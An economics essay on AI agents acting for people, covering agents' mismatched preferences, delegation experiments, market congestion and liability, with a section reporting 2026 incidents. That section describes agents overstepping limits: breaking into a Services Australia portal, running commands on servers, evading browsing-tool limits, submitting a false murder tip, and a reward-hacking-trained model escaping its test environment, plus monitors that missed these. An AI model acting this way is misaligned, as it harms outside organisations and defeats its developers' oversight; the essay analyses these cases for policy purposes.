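Suppose a guest values each hotel option at the human average. If a harbour view costs 500 dollars extra, the guest would want it but Gemini would turn it down, leaving the guest 271 dollars worse off. If a refundable booking costs 400 dollars extra, Gemini would buy it although the guest values it at only 122 dollars, and the guest would lose 278 dollars. Real guests vary, and Reusens and colleagues use the human figures to give a sense of scale, not as the right answers.

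Wording explains part of the gap. The description of the hotel club mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails, and when the researchers removed these details, Llama's valuation of club access fell from $1,874 to $864. A hotel could exploit this by writing more about whatever it wants to sell.

Telling the models about the user moved their choices in the right direction, but often too far. When the researchers added three past choices in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the value of club access rose to 6 to 10 times its earlier level. Gemini always picked the cheapest room for a student on a tight budget. For a business traveller whose company paid for everything, its choices implied a value of over 92,000 dollars for club access, meaning that price hardly affected them. Smaller models did worse, and some picked whichever room came first.

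*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compares 17 models with human shoppers in more than 80,000 trials. For 14 of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of being selected by 30 to 80 percentage points. The models often responded to such cues 3 to 10 times as strongly as people did. This may not be bad for users, since a good rating may be a sign of a good product and people may give ratings too little weight. But it gives sellers more reason to inflate their ratings.

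An agent can also fail its user by being inconsistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that every model tested has its own default attitude to risk when its instructions don't specify one, and that this attitude changes with how the options are presented. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trading partner can charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle at the user's expense.

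### What users expect of their agents

A user who knew about these differences could keep the affected decisions and delegate the rest. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested whether people know about them. They paid 300 Americans to make nine economic choices and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose for a human user in the same situations, with a bonus for accurate predictions. The chatbot, GPT-4o, answered without showing any reasoning and had no information about the user's tastes.

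| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens in 60 days that are as good as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

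In eight of the nine problems, the average prediction differed from the average human choice in the same direction as the AI's actual choice, but by at most a fifth as much. In the ninth, the 100-token bet, it differed in the wrong direction. People also expected the AI to share their own tastes. Someone who gave away 10 more tokens out of 100 than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. Participants with more experience of AI tools did not predict any better.

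He and colleagues use a simple model to show the losses these mistakes can cause. A user can study a problem, at a cost of c, and choose correctly; take a default without studying the problem; or let the AI choose. The loss from a wrong choice is the square of its distance from the right one. The default's average loss is σ², the variance of the right choice. The AI's choice is off by b, so its loss is b², but the user believes it is off by only rb, where r is less than 1.

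Suppose σ² = 4, r = ½ and c = 5. With an AI that is off by 5, the user expects a loss of 6.25 from delegating, so he chooses the default and loses 4. With an AI that is off by 3, he expects a loss of 2.25, so he delegates and loses 9. The improvement in the AI more than doubles his loss, because he now relies on an AI that is still worse than the default. In the experiment, the measure corresponding to r never exceeded about 0.2, and at r = 0.2 a user would expect only 4% of the true loss from delegating.

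Expecting an AI to share one's tastes has a similar effect. People with moderately unusual tastes may delegate even though they would do better with the default. Those with slightly unusual tastes lose little by delegating, and those with very unusual tastes can see that the AI won't suit them.

These users' mistakes are not part of the welfare wedge, because the terms a principal chooses while misjudging the agent are not the principal's optimum. A study that treated those terms as the optimum would wrongly include the mistakes in the wedge.

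GPT-4o is an old model, and there is some evidence that newer ones match people better. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* reports an experiment in which GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose which life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this without any information about the individual. If 70% of people prefer one story, two random people agree 58% of the time, while a model that always picks the more popular story agrees with 70% of people and makes the wrong choice for the other 30%.

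### An agent with two objectives

The company that operates an agent may also want something the user does not. *Welfare-Opaque Income* tests this with five AI models choosing weekly working hours for workers who earn between about $12 and $58 an hour. Each model saw 27 scored options, from 5 to 70 hours. The score was after-tax income minus a penalty for effort and minus half of any shortfall below $400 a week. The researchers ran 4,500 trials with different wages, taxes and instructions.

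The agent picked the highest score every time when its instructions included only the worker's interests. *Welfare-Opaque Income* reports that the models differed in how they responded when the instructions added a conflicting objective. Claude mostly kept to the highest score, GLM mainly chose fewer hours, GPT-mini chose more hours, and Qwen sometimes chose fewer and sometimes more. GPT-mini and Qwen increased hours mainly for workers with low wages.

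The perfect result under faithful instructions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was shown the score and only had to pick the largest number. When the researchers supplied a formula instead, agreement with the intended ranking was much lower, and when they supplied only the underlying facts, there was almost no agreement. The losses may also be small. In the 15 combinations of wage and tax, the best option beat the second best by between 0.5 and 9 points, where a point is worth about a dollar a week. The score also covers only the worker. If a platform gained from the extra hours, one would have to subtract its gain from the worker's loss to calculate a welfare wedge.

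### What happens to the other party

The prisoner's dilemma in He and colleagues' experiment does include a second party, and we can roughly calculate the effect on that person from their figures. Each player got 80 tokens if both cooperated and 70 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 90 and the other player got 60. Defecting therefore always gained a player 10 tokens and reduced the other player's payoff by 20.

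GPT-4o cooperated 10% of the time and people 57%. On average, a person who delegated to GPT-4o would earn 4.7 tokens more than by choosing personally, and the other player would earn 9.5 less. If both delegated, each would end up 4.7 tokens worse off. A principal who cared only about tokens would delegate anyway, since the larger loss falls on someone else. (People who cooperate may also value doing so for its own sake, which the tokens do not measure.)

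The same model was generous when it divided money, but whether delegating to it would raise or lower the total depended on the situation. GPT-4o gave a stranger 49 tokens out of 100, while people gave 27. These gifts did not change the total. When the stranger got two tokens for each one given, GPT-4o gave 64 and people gave 29, so delegating would raise the total by 35. When the stranger got only half a token for each one given, GPT-4o again gave more than people did, so delegating would lower the total by about 5.

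Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, find that most models tend to choose equal splits and show stronger inequality aversion than human participants. But when the researchers hid the social context of the choice, the models moved towards maximising their own payoff. A firm could therefore easily make an agent less generous by describing the task differently.

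### Dishonesty by delegation

A principal may want an agent to do something that he would rather not do himself or explicitly order. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, reports experiments in which people instructed AI agents in tasks where cheating paid. People sought more cheating when they could get it without telling the agent exactly what to do.

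In the standard theory of delegation, a principal grants discretion because the agent knows more. Here, discretion instead lets the principal gain from dishonesty without spelling it out. The loss falls on whoever is cheated, so the harm is external. The design of the agent's controls also matters, because a developer who asks users only for a general goal may get more requests to cheat than one who makes them write explicit rules.

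People have long used human agents in a similar way. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants could choose another person to decide how much to donate. Participants tended to choose the agents who would donate least, and donations fell.

The study of collective risk found the opposite for artificial agents. In a collective risk dilemma, group members must together contribute enough to avoid a loss for everyone. The results may differ because a selfish agent in that game puts its own principal's money at risk, while a dishonest agent in the other experiment takes money from someone else.

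### How people react to someone else's AI

Delegation can also change how other people behave. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five two-player games for money. In each pair, ChatGPT might decide for one player, who still received the payoff. In some treatments chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, and in others the player chose. The table shows how often people behaved cooperatively towards their partner when they knew whether the partner or ChatGPT had made the partner's decision.

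| Behaviour | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperating in a stag hunt, where cooperation pays only if both do it | 76% | 70% |
| Making the most common choice in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

People also made lower offers when ChatGPT would decide whether to accept them. Dvorak and colleagues combined the decisions in all the games into a 0-to-1 index of their effect on payoffs. The index was 0.63 when the partner had chosen to delegate, compared with 0.71 when the partner had decided personally. Letting people set ChatGPT to match their own personality did not remove the loss.

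When people did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, the loss disappeared. The index was 0.71, compared with 0.69 for a partner known to be human, even though people expected others to delegate. Others did delegate 41% of decisions, and only slightly fewer, 38%, when the use of ChatGPT was visible. Principals may have anticipated the bad reaction and avoided some of it.

The first version of the study, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), described these effects as changes in welfare. The published version refers to payoffs, which is more accurate. The index measures only how people's own decisions affect payoffs, not how ChatGPT's do, so it cannot show whether delegation made the pair better or worse off overall.

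The principal also bears some of the loss. When a person refuses to cooperate with a principal who has delegated in a prisoner's dilemma, that person gains and the principal loses. A principal who foresees this already has a reason to delegate less. In the trust game and the stag hunt, both players can lose from the lack of trust, but the principal will ignore the other player's share.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) gives a reason not to conclude from these results that it is better to hide the use of AI. It studies markets in which an expert knows what a customer needs but the customer cannot judge this even afterwards, as when a garage recommends an expensive repair. The experts could let a language model set prices and choose treatments, and a large majority did so under every set of rules. A small majority of them gave the model an objective that included the customer's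 payoff, although profit carried much more weight overall.

Where experts had no liability and the model's default was to maximise the experts' profit, revealing that default drove customers away. Concealing it increased the number of completed transactions but lowered customers' average gains, because customers were less likely to avoid fraudulent treatment. Knowing about the AI mainly made people more suspicious in Dvorak and colleagues' games, but in the market for expert services suspicion protected customers. A planner would therefore care more about whether customers know the AI's objective than whether they know an AI is involved.

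### Bargaining with advisers, coaches and delegates

When several people use agents at once, the best measure of the result is the group's total gain. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) measured this gain for 243 people who bargained in groups of three. Each player had chips of different colours and privately knew what each colour was worth to them. A player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two could accept or decline. If both accepted, one of them was chosen at random to make the trade. A game lasted nine turns, and players received a bonus based on their gains.

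Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each, and players could decline the help in every turn. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and a player who had accepted its help could not stop it. All three used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Zhu and colleagues measured each group's gain as a share of the most it could have gained if everyone's values had been public. They compared the results with those of 72 people who had played without AI in an earlier study.

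| Help available | Share of possible gain | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 21% |
| Adviser | 54% | 44% |
| Coach | 56% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62% | 19% |

Delegates helped because they proposed larger and less even trades. People tend to offer one chip for one chip, which seems fair but misses many trades that would benefit both sides. The adviser suggested better offers too, but players changed or rejected almost 30% of them.

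Players who made all their own offers also did well when others could use delegates. They got 21.8% of the possible group gain on average, compared with 17.9% for players in games without AI and 20.1% for those who used the delegate. Zhu and colleagues attribute roughly half of the total improvement to these non-users. If this is right, people delegate too little, because a player who uses a delegate improves the offers that others receive but does not share in their gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the private and social benefit of delegating has the opposite sign.

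However, the evidence for this is thin. After a correction for testing several effects at once, a difference as large as the delegate's overall advantage would occur by chance 10% of the time, and one as large as the benefit to non-users 16% of the time. Players chose whether to use the delegate, so users and non-users may have differed in other ways. The comparison group without AI played in a separate study, although Zhu and colleagues checked that its recruitment, pay and interface were the same.

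The players' preference for the adviser has two possible explanations with different consequences for welfare. Many said they wanted to stay in control. If control is valuable in itself, a planner should count it as a benefit, and these players were willing to accept the lower gain to keep it. But players could not tell from the instructions how good the agent was, so they may have underestimated it. In that case, better information would benefit them and probably the other players too.

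Other researchers have let people write instructions for an agent that then negotiates alone. Zhu and colleagues point out that those experiments leave out how much control users want to keep. Players in *Choose Your Agent* let an available delegate make fewer than half of their offers.

The game is also very different from most negotiations. Players could not talk freely, had no reputation to protect, and played only one game with each kind of help. Over more games, they might have learned to trust the delegate, or stopped using it after a bad trade.

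### Agents that describe what people want

Agents can improve joint outcomes without negotiating. Many methods of allocating jobs or places work better if people state how much they want each option, but doing so takes a lot of effort. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (2025), Rusak, Manning and Horton asked people to describe in their own words which roles they would like. A language model turned each description into numerical values, which the researchers fed into three allocation methods. In one, random serial dictatorship, people choose in random order. Another, the Hylland-Zeckhauser method, gives everyone an equal budget of artificial money to spend on chances of getting each role.

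*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay that presents a market simulation, describes a related experiment by the same three researchers. People ranked between 10 and 100 jobs, and as the list grew, their effort levelled off and their rankings became less reliable. A language model that worked from a short description did not have this problem, because assessing one more job takes it almost no extra effort.

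The same essay cites a contrary theoretical result by the economist Annie Liang. If personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people in person leads to a better match than searching through infinitely many AI representations of people, because errors in the representations add up faster than the benefits of a wider search.

### Simulated markets and congestion

Simulations replace people with computer programs, so researchers can study markets much larger than a laboratory could hold. They can build their own simulation or use a shared one, such as the open-source Magentic Marketplace (2025). *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey of markets with AI agents, predicts that agents will lower the costs of searching and contracting but also cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. It describes the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

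*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* studies congestion. Simulated customers look for contractors, and each customer has hidden weights on six contractor attributes. A customer either fills in a standard form or writes a free-form description for a language model to interpret. A match forms if it is good enough for both sides, and its value to the customer is calculated from the true weights, minus the search cost.

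With few customers, the language model produced better matches. Most of the benefit came from its reading of the text rather than from follow-up questions. But when every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many messages, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. Introducing a price, so that agents could signal how strongly their customers wanted a match, restored most of the lost welfare.

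An invented example shows why each customer's best strategy can be wasteful. Ten customers compete for replies worth €100 in total, and each customer's share of the replies equals their share of the messages sent. A message costs one cent in computing. If each agent serves its customer perfectly, it sends 900 messages, because any further message would cost more than it brings in. Together the customers spend €90 on messages, although one message each would have given them the same replies for 10 cents. Almost all of the €90 is welfare wedge, as with the faithful agents in delegation games.

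Cheaper computing would not help, because if a message cost a tenth as much, the agents would send ten times as many and still spend €90. But if the contractor charged nine cents per message, each agent would send only 90. The customers would still spend €90, but €81 of it would go to the contractor and €9 would be wasted, so total welfare would rise from €10 to €91.

This mechanism alone doesn't explain the full collapse in the simulation. If contractors had answered as many messages as before, a fivefold increase in messages would have lowered the response rate from 48% to about 10%. The rate fell to 2%, so they answered only about a fifth as many as before. The 88% loss therefore depends on how the simulated contractors cope with overload. Real contractors might use their own agents to sort the messages, which could prevent much of the damage.

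A simulation like this can show that a set of rules leads to congestion even when no agent misbehaves, and it can compare remedies under identical conditions. It cannot measure how much real people would lose, because its creators chose the payoffs and the simulated customers cannot leave or change their instructions after bad results. The assumption that everyone uses an agent is also extreme, since in the experiments with real stakes, people delegated about 40% of their decisions in Dvorak and colleagues' games and just under half of their offers in *Choose Your Agent*.

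The benefit of a price also depends on how accurately agents estimate what their users would pay. In Reusens and colleagues' hotel experiment, three past choices were enough to raise a model's valuation of club access tenfold. If agents made similar mistakes when bidding for a contractor's attention, a price would still reduce the number of messages, but the replies would go to the customers whose agents most overestimated what they would pay.

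## Reports on AI agents in use

In 2026, AI developers disclosed a series of cases in which their agents took actions that nobody had asked for on other people's computer systems. The developers were training or testing most of these agents, not running them for customers, so the developer was the principal and any harm fell on outsiders.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The company wanted the model to use published statistics, according to its statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model had trouble finding them and got into a non-public part of a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.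 It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent entered the site early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public, and staff there noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent, and the public learned of it on 24 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response.

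Like the agent's owner, the site's owner had been unaware of the breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect it.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model falsely claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the department's system marked the tip as spam and it never reached the unit that vets tips.

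Anthropic had one of its AI models invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

The farm owner in the theory of discretion listed the actions his manager could take, whereas Anthropic listed actions its agent could not take. An action that nobody thought of is banned under the first kind of list and allowed under the second. The principal loses the benefit of a useful action if the first list overlooks it, but a harmful action overlooked by the second may harm someone else. A principal who counts only its own payoff will therefore tend to ban too little.

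Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the false tip with other cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, accessed data behind a fee or an access token, or got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

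The delays differ a good deal between cases:

| Case | Agent acted | Developer found out | Affected organisation told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Three break-ins during security tests (Anthropic) | By 23 July | 24 July | 27 July |
| A fourth such break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September |

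Philadelphia's police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". For 72 of the 81 days, Anthropic did not know what its agent had done. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was unaware for up to 54 days and then knew for at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia.

### What the developers knew about their agents

The theory of hidden effort assumes that the principal cannot observe what the agent does, but these developers had records of what their agents did and had not read them. With billions of runs, reading the records takes the most resources, and the principal chooses how much to read as one of the terms of the delegation.

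A review of transcripts can miss serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three break-ins. It had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then ran an automated filter over 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter picked out, but found no other case as serious. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may miss some of the same problems.

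Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but mostly ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Within about a month of the first disclosures, the company had installed software that blocks an agent's attempt to leave its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI told Australia that its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare breach and flagged it for staff to review.

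Both companies added these controls so quickly that the cost of having them earlier was probably not prohibitive. They may have underestimated the risk, in which case the earlier terms were a mistake and the resulting harm is not part of the welfare wedge. Or they may have judged the risk correctly but cared less about it while outsiders bore the harm, until publicity made another incident more damaging to them. That would be a wedge, which the new controls would have partly closed. The disclosures fit both explanations.

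The agent sometimes started out no better informed than its principal. In all four of Anthropic's break-ins, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. Claude came across evidence of the connection before the testers did, but tended to dismiss or misread it. Anthropic later advised testers to tell the model what it must not do instead of giving it assurances about its surroundings.

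A developer may also be unaware of the aims it has trained into an agent. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which cheating earned a reward. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. In the spring, the company had flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix for faults such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. It suspects that faults it did not catch contributed to the break-ins.

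### What the public learned, and when

The second information gap arises when the developer knows about a problem and the affected organisation does not. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking first has some merit, since a false alarm would waste an agency's time. But Services Australia was meanwhile running a site without knowing about a flaw that OpenAI knew was there. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that OpenAI now accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Anthropic told the organisations in its first three cases within three days of finding those cases.

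OpenAI's first notice, an email, was also less complete than its statement at the end of September. The email mentioned no evidence of access to credentials, but the statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The statement covered four Australian agencies, and OpenAI later added a fifth, whose fire records a model had queried in ways that revealed non-public technical details.

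Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* describes OpenAI's framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, published six days after the email. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", which would explain why the Medicare breach was missing from the first six reports. Publicising a flaw before the system's owner has fixed it invites attackers, which justifies a delay in telling the public but not in telling the owner. The Slow Track also means that cases with external harm, which matter most for the wedge, are the last to become public.

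Some cases became public through third parties. CTech, citing Reuters, describes OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki. OpenAI officials had known about the takeover for weeks without disclosing it, and the company discussed it publicly only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI then said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

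The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 attempts by two models to compromise real people and organisations during its tests in July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute was running the agents, so the developers were outsiders. OpenAI, for example, heard on 3 August about a test that had begun on 25 July.

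Outside reviewers can narrow the information gap between a developer and the public, but the developer still controls much of what they can publish. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

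A planner worried about the pace of AI development might redact the same passages. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and a reader cannot tell how much that influenced the decision. An earlier Anthropic report on the risks of its models gave broader grounds for redaction: Anthropic removed text that might increase the risk of misuse, and text whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. The second ground compares a private cost with a social benefit, as a planner would, but Anthropic both bears the cost and makes the comparison. As a check, Anthropic asks internal and external reviewers who see the full text whether the cuts are appropriate.

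METR is also reviewing Anthropic's break-ins, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks and that both sides can extend.

### Who bore the cost

In Australia, the burden fell mostly on the public sector. Services Australia's security staff had to confirm the flaw, fix it and investigate, partly overnight. The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and is considering AI safety legislation for 2027. In Philadelphia, a spam filter prevented most of the harm. If the tip had got through, detectives would have spent time on it, and a victim's family might have gained false hope.

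Some losses to outsiders are not losses to society. When Claude gets data behind a paywall without paying, the owner loses the fee and Anthropic saves it. If copying the data costs nothing, the direct effect is only a transfer. Over time, however, owners who cannot charge may publish less.

The developers also faced consequences. OpenAI cut off live internet access in the research environments involved and paused training and testing with tools for its most capable models. Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models, along with some higher-risk training, for several weeks. Both companies faced public anger, and OpenAI faced a lawsuit over the July break-in at Hugging Face. To the extent that a developer expects such consequences, it takes outsiders' harm into account, and the wedge is smaller.

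But a developer largely escapes the public's reaction if nobody finds out. Prompt disclosure lets the affected organisation repair its system and warns other developers, but it embarrasses the company that discloses. The social return on disclosing a day earlier is therefore likely to exceed the private return, which creates a separate marginal wedge for disclosure.

### What usage data can show

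Companies that deploy agents decide when a person must approve an action. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in the background and can stop a conversation. Because the service can miss problems, OpenAI advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions, but each customer decides which actions count as consequential.

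Records of approvals and interruptions would reveal these choices. One such record is Allianz's figure that almost half of German pet insurance claims go through without human handling. It shows how much autonomy the insurer grants, but not how much a planner would grant. In the invented insurance example, the company's records would show that employees review 5% of claims, but not that the socially best share was 20%, because that depends on what errors cost the customer.

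A low rate of intervention is just as hard to interpret. A user who rarely stops an agent may have found it reliable, which is no cause for concern. The user may instead not be watching, which may be a mistake, or may be watching but have little to lose from the agent's errors, which can produce a wedge. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know how often the agent was wrong when nobody intervened and who bore the losses.

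### Why the incidents do not give the size of the wedge

The disclosed cases show that agents can harm people outside the arrangement, as models of breaches assume, but not how often this happens. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins among 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Its wider search found four among 481 million, or one in about 120 million. The first rate comes from security tests, which push a model to be persistent, while the second includes a huge number of runs in which the agent may have had no internet access. Neither rate describes agents working for ordinary customers, which have safeguards that developers removed or reduced for many of these tests.

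Selection can make the problem look more or less serious than it is. OpenAI prioritises the most severe cases, so the published ones are probably worse than average. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that the company had notified "dozens" of organisations but found that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research. On the other hand, undetected cases go unreported, and the review was expected to take months. The developers do take some cases seriously. Anthropic was most concerned by one in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library.

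Benefits are also missing. The research tasks that led to the Medicare breach were meant to make a model better at finding and analysing public information, which would be of some value to its users. The breach also alerted Services Australia to a flaw that a criminal might otherwise have found first.

Even a complete list of harms would not be enough to measure the wedge, which also depends on the cost of preventing them. Suppose a developer's agents do €50,000 of damage to outsiders in a year, the developer pays for none of it, and a control that costs €20,000 would prevent all of it. The developer doesn't buy the control but a planner would, so the wedge is €30,000. If the control costs €80,000, the planner wouldn't buy it either and the wedge is zero, though the incident reports would be identical.

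## Liability, charges and certification

The standard remedy for external harm is to make the principal pay for it. A developer that had to pay for all the damage its agents do to outsiders would buy every control that prevents more damage than it costs, as a planner would. Other sources of the welfare wedge need other instruments, and each instrument requires an authority to observe something different.

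| Source of the wedge | Instrument | What the authority must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Charge per unit of the action | The amount of the action and the harm per unit |
| Harm to outsiders | Liability | The harm and who caused it |
| Harm larger than the firm's assets | Compulsory insurance or a safety rule | The firm's precautions |
| Saving on the agent's rent | Subsidy or minimum purchase | The value of the work and the agent's possible costs |
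| A platform's power to shut out agents | Certification | The risk an agent poses |
| An agent that serves someone other than its user | Duty of loyalty | Conflicts of interest |

### Charging for harm

In the fertiliser example, with a bias of b = 0.2 and harm of 0.2 per unit, the owner capped his manager at 0.8 and the planner wanted 0.6. If the government charges the owner t per unit, his best cap becomes

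c = 1 − b − t,

so a charge of 0.2 leads him to choose 0.6 himself.

To levy the charge, the government must know how much fertiliser the farm uses and how much each unit harms the river. It doesn't need to know what any field requires or how biased the manager is, though it would need to know the bias to set the cap by law. If the bias were really 0.3, the planner's cap would be 0.5. The owner would choose that cap in response to the same charge, but a legal cap of 0.6 would be too loose.

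If the charge covers half the harm, the cap falls only to 0.7. This still removes about 71% of the wedge, because the first cuts in the cap remove the most.

A charge works less well when it is on something only loosely related to the harm. Most of an AI agent's actions are harmless, so a charge per action would mostly discourage useful work. A charge on computing capacity can even lower welfare in some sectors, as it did in Pinter's two-sector economy.

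### Liability

Liability is a charge that a court imposes after harm occurs. Nobody has to work out in advance which actions are dangerous, but someone has to notice the harm and trace it to its source. If people downstream do this half the time, the owner expects to pay for half the harm and sets the cap at 0.7.

A court could double the damages to make up for the cases that escape liability, if it knew how many there were. But this would also double what a firm gains by hiding an incident. When a breach would show up only in a developer's own records, as in the Medicare case, heavy damages give the developer a reason not to look. Lower damages for firms that report promptly would weaken this incentive.

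Liability also fails when a firm cannot pay for the damage it causes, a problem Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing €10 million of damage, and a control costing €60,000 would halve that chance. The control prevents an expected €100,000 of damage, so it is worth buying. But a firm with assets of €5 million can lose only €5 million. The control saves that firm an expected €50,000, which is less than the control costs, so the firm doesn't buy it.

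Compulsory insurance solves this problem if the insurer can see whether the firm has the control, because the premium for full cover then falls from €200,000 to €100,000 when the firm buys the control. If the insurer cannot see the control, the premium is the same with or without it, so the firm still has no reason to buy it. The remaining option is a rule that requires the control, but the authority must then know that the control exists and is worth its cost.

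Shavell's earlier paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), compared liability with regulation. Liability does better when firms know more than the regulator about the risks and the cost of reducing them, and it requires administrative effort only when harm occurs. Regulation does better when firms could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Shavell concluded that a combination is often best. With AI agents, there are strong reasons for each approach. Developers know far more about their systems than any regulator does, but an agent can do more damage than a small company is worth, and victims may never learn whose agent it was.

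An AI agent usually involves several companies, so the law must also decide which of them pays for harm. Legal scholar Noam Kolt warns in *Governing AI Agents* against simply copying agency law, under which a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has. If the same rule applied to AI agents, operators could reduce their liability by supervising them less. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it.

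Contracts can undo such an allocation. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider whose commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If the customers are well informed and can pay, this may do little harm, since they will demand a lower price or a safer agent. If a customer has few assets, the result depends on whether victims can still sue the provider, which a contract between the provider and its customer does not normally prevent.

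### When the wedge comes from saving on rent

Charging for harm does not stop a principal from buying too little in order to pay less rent. In the example with hidden costs, buying 4 units instead of 6 from a high-cost agent harmed nobody outside the arrangement, so no charge would have applied.

When output also causes external harm, a charge for that harm can increase the wedge. Suppose each unit does 1 of harm, which lowers the efficient outputs to 7 units from a low-cost agent and 5 from a high-cost one. Without a charge, the principal buys 8 and 4, and the wedge is 0.5. With a charge equal to the harm, it buys 7 and 3. The low-cost agent's output is then efficient, but the high-cost agent's is two units too low instead of one, and the wedge rises to 1.

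A subsidy can correct the cut in output. In the original example without harm, a subsidy of 2 on each of the first 6 units leads the principal to buy the efficient quantities, 8 units from a low-cost agent and 6 from a high-cost one. The subsidy must stop at 6 units because subsidizing every unit would make the principal buy too much from a low-cost agent. To set the subsidy, the authority needs to know the two possible costs, their odds and the value of the goods. Alternatively, it could forbid orders of fewer than 6 units, and would then need to know only the value of the goods and the higher cost.

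If the agent is an AI whose rent is pure waste, these corrections are unnecessary and a charge for the external harm works as intended.

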